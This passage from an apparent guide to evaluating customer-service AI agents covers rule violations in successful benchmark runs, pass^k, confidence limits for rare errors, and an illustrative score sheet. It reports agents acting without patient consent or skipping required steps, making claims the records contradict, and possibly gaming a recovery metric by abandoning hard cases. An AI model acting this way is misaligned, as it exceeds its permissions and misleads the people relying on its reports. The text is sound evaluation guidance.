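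Newer work also finds that agents break rules in runs that reach the right outcome. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handling cases on behalf of patients reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. Across all runs, most of the missing permissions concerned the patient's consent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 tau2-bench runs with a perfect score by the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these violations were skipped steps that happened to do no damage in that run, such as not using a required tool for a calculation.

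A shop has to look for such runs as well as false successes. Ordinary code can use the log to check many rules, such as whether the customer gave approval before the first write.

### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time sounds reliable. If eight customers make unrelated requests, the chance that all eight succeed is:

0.9⁸ = 0.43

So in more than half of such groups, at least one customer has a problem.

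An agent's average success rate doesn't determine how often it will succeed eight times in a row on the same request, because some requests are easier than others. If an agent always succeeded on 90% of requests and never on the rest, it would succeed eight times in a row on 90% of them. *τ-Bench* introduced a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* attempts. In the retail tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5 would have completed 0.79⁴, or 39%, of tasks four times in a row, but it completed 58%. The team should therefore measure repeated success directly.

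Rare errors need many more runs. Suppose the agent makes no harmful edit in 100 independent runs. If its true rate of harmful edits is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

In a shop with 1,000 requests a day, a 3% rate of harmful edits would mean 30 of them a day. If *n* runs produce no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a team needs about 3,000 runs without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

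Running 20 requests five times each also makes 100 runs, but runs of the same request aren't independent. In the extreme case, where each request either always causes the error or never does, the 100 runs contain no more information than 20, and the limit rises to about 14%. *Task Success Is Not Enough* allows for such dependence in its statistics by treating the 47 templates, rather than the 201 tasks, as the independent units. The choice of requests also restricts what a test can show, because a test without gift orders provides no evidence about refunds for gifts.

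### A score sheet

Suppose the team tests 300 different requests, each once normally and once with an injected fault. The sheet might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | Normal runs with the right end state and no broken rule | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Collateral changes | Normal runs that changed something the request didn't concern | 9 of 300 (3%) |
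| False reports | Normal runs with a claim that the records contradict or don't support | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Detection | Wrong normal runs that the shop's checks stopped | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| False alarms | Correct normal runs that the checks stopped | 8 of 270 (3%) |
| Recovery | Requests that succeeded normally and also succeeded with the fault | 216 of 270 (80%) |
| Time to recovery | Time from the fault until the order was correct | Median 40 seconds, longest 25 minutes |
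| User effort | Messages the customer had to write, and unnecessary questions from the agent | 2.4 messages and 0.3 questions per request |

Six of the 300 requests (2%) led to wrong orders that got past the checks. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The checks also stopped 32 orders, 8 of which were correct. At 1,000 requests a day, the shop should expect about 20 wrong orders to get past the checks and about 107 orders to need an employee's attention. Stricter checks would let fewer wrong orders through but would probably leave more orders for employees to handle.

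The time to recovery covers only the 216 requests that recovered. The team should report the number that didn't, 54, beside it, because otherwise an agent could improve its median by giving up on difficult cases. An agent that never asks questions would score well on user effort, so the team should count only unnecessary questions against an agent. In the AppWorld-UL tests, 80 to 91% of the agents' questions were necessary in successful runs, compared with 40 to 47% in failed ones.

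When the team changes the model, the tools or the instructions, it should rerun the same requests and compare each row. An overall score could rise because of ten more correct edits even if the number of false reports doubled.
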